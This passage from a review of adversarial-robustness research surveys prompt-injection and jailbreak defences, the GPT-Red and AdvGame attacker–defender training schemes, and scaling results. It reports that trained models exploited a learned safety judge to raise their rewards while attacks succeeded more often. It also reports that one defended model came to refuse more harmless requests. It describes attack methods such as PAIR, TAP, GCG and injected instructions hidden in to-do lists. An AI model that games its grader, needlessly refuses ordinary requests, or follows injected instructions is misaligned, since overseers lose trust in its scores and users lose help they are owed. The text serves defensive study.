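| PIGuard | filters out suspicious text | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | filters out suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
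| ProtectAI | filters out suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The last three rows are for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. Nasr and colleagues also attacked PIGuard and succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 28% in AutoDojo. Their larger budget may explain the gap, though the set-ups differed in other ways.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test can also be due to the model rather than the defence. In AutoDojo, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

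In 2025, people were still better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69% of them. A scenario counted as broken by people if any participant succeeded, so the human result is weak evidence of what a single person could do.

### Whether larger models resist better

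In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them by adding a few tokens to each input. Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another one-fiftieth its size.

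Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data and found that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence. Its original training takes about ten times as much compute as the smaller model's, so defence becomes a smaller part of the total.

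But attackers can use more compute too. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack. This is an extrapolation, and it applies only to attacks like those used in training. Training on attacks at the end of the text did not reliably protect models of any size against attacks at the beginning.

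Attacks on a larger model can also take more compute but still succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt would help most. To succeed half the time, it needed 20 times as much compute against the larger version. Most of that increase probably comes from the compute needed to run a model 14 times as large. An attack based on ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much compute against the larger version. With ten queries, it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 99% against the smaller version.

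Later training doesn't always help either. Tulu 3, an open model, went through three stages of training after learning to predict text. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage and 90% after the last. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, reduced the success rate of one attack, which repeatedly rewrites the request, from 98% to 75%. But it raised the success rate of the parameter-based attack from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would have concluded that the model had become safer.

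*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) finds that jailbreak success depends on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. On the paper's median trend line, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds about 31% of the time. The paper forecasts that human attackers will become less effective once models surpass them, if current attack methods remain typical.

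The results in Go are a reason to doubt that forecast. The cyclic adversary played like a novice but beat KataGo because it had trained against KataGo, so an attacker's general ability does not measure how much it has learned about a particular victim.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer and can reason for longer on harder problems. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models from OpenAI. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In many tests with a clear right answer, attack success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even though it had not been trained against these attacks.

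Longer reasoning was a less reliable defense against requests that might break the developer's rules. Attackers often found a wording that the rules did not clearly forbid, and more time to apply a rule does not help much if the rule is ambiguous.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with a budget of 16,000. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests. These tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they don't show how an attacker would adapt to a model that reasons for longer.

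The result reverses if attackers can read the reasoning and a forbidden token there counts as a failure. Suppose each token of reasoning has a small chance $p$ of revealing something it should not. The chance of at least one failure in $L$ tokens is then

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In one model that Wu and colleagues tested, robustness to injections by this measure fell from about 90% to below 20%. A leaked password does harm wherever it appears, but an injected instruction that the model mentions and then rejects may do none.

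Extra reasoning also seems to help most where a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which tested models that take both images and text, argues that reasoning protects them better the more an attacked input resembles their training data. KataGo's search has a similar limit, because it relies on a network that evaluates rings of stones poorly.

### GPT-Red: attacker and defenders that improve together

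Tseng and colleagues needed a faster way to find varied attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attempt at this on a very large scale. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, with about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. In outline, each round of training works like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
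2. The attacker edits one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that go beyond what a real attacker could change.
4. The defender reads the final version and carries on with its task. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task.
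5. Both models learn from the result.

A defender that refuses everything earns little, because it has to finish the task as well.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of strategies. Similarly, attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the rest, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular faults.

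GPT-Red found successful attacks in more scenarios than human attackers did in a 2025 competition, whereas Nasr and colleagues had found that humans outperformed automated search. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending business in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real business. Limiting queries to a live system is therefore a weak defence if an attacker can build a good copy of it.

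OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model then resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts in a test using attacks and types of task held out of training. The test included GPT-Red's strongest attacks, while training had used the weaker half. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that resisting fixed attacks can be weak evidence of resistance to attackers who adapt.

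In a better test, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks in scenarios that neither model had trained on. Its attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. However, GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, while GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. In Go, victims also beat the adversaries they had trained against, but then lost to new ones trained against the finished victim. None of these GPT-5.6 results comes from an attacker trained against the finished model. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

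### AdvGame and the problem of nonsense

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present AdvGame, a smaller project first released in December 2025. It also trains an attacker and a defender together, but against jailbreaks. They argue against making the game zero-sum, because an attacker that gained whatever the defender lost could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

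In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests. It rewords harmful requests so that the defender will answer them, and tries to get the defender to refuse harmless ones. This goal excludes wins from which the victim learns nothing useful, as does requiring a saboteur in a cooperative game to be rational.

The table shows attack success before and after this training. The defender had not trained on any of the three attacks.

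| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B: before, after | Llama 3.1 8B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which rewrites the request in readable language | 45.0%, 7.2% | 42.5%, 9.1% |
| TAP, which searches over such rewrites | 48.8%, 10.0% | 49.0%, 12.8% |
| GCG, which adds tokens that need not make sense | 61.6%, 25.3% | 42.8%, 24.4% |

AdvGame trains only on readable attacks, which probably explains why GCG's remaining success rate is higher. Training also reduced compliance with one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama's compliance rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so its safety may come partly from refusing more often. Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

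Training against an attacker that improves explained only part of the defender's robustness. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker from getting better at jailbreaking, attack success against Qwen rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on one fixed test but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on another. They also prove that their game has a single equilibrium, but the proof assumes that training can set the response to each prompt separately, which a neural network can't do. In practice the defender learns from the prompts the attacker sends, so prompts the attacker doesn't send remain a problem.

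A fixed learned grader, a network that scores answers during training, can also be exploited, much as a frozen Go program can, even if nobody intends an attack. Training rewards a model for whatever the grader scores highly, including bad answers, so the model can learn to exploit the grader's errors. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic safety graders have this weakness, and AdvGame provides an example. When its judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing two, the rewards in training looked better, but attack success rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on one test and from 8.5% to 30.8% on another. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the models exploiting the judge. Updating the grader or checking its scores by other means can help, but a high score from the grader used in training is poor evidence that the answers are good.

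### Limiting what an agent may do

A developer can also restrict an agent's actions so that an attack does little harm even if it fools the model. One simple example is checking a chess model's moves against the rules. Among the defences in AutoDojo, Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given request. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from so that, for instance, text from a stranger's email cannot determine who receives a payment.

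These defences held up better than filters. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard. They also did not always cost more. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Progent and ROPE cost at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. (Four of AutoDojo's authors also developed ROPE.)

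The advantage was clearest when users gave vague instructions, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list, where a malicious instruction can pass for another item. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attacker succeeded 54.2% of the time on these tasks, compared with 17.3% on tasks where the user specified the whole action, such as "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street". Against Progent, ROPE and a third restrictive defence, DRIFT, its success rate never exceeded 11% on either kind of task.

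Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT give the agent read-only permission for many vague requests. This stops the attacker from changing anything, but presumably it often stops the agent from doing what the user wanted too. Restricting actions also doesn't prevent jailbreaks in which the answer itself is harmful.
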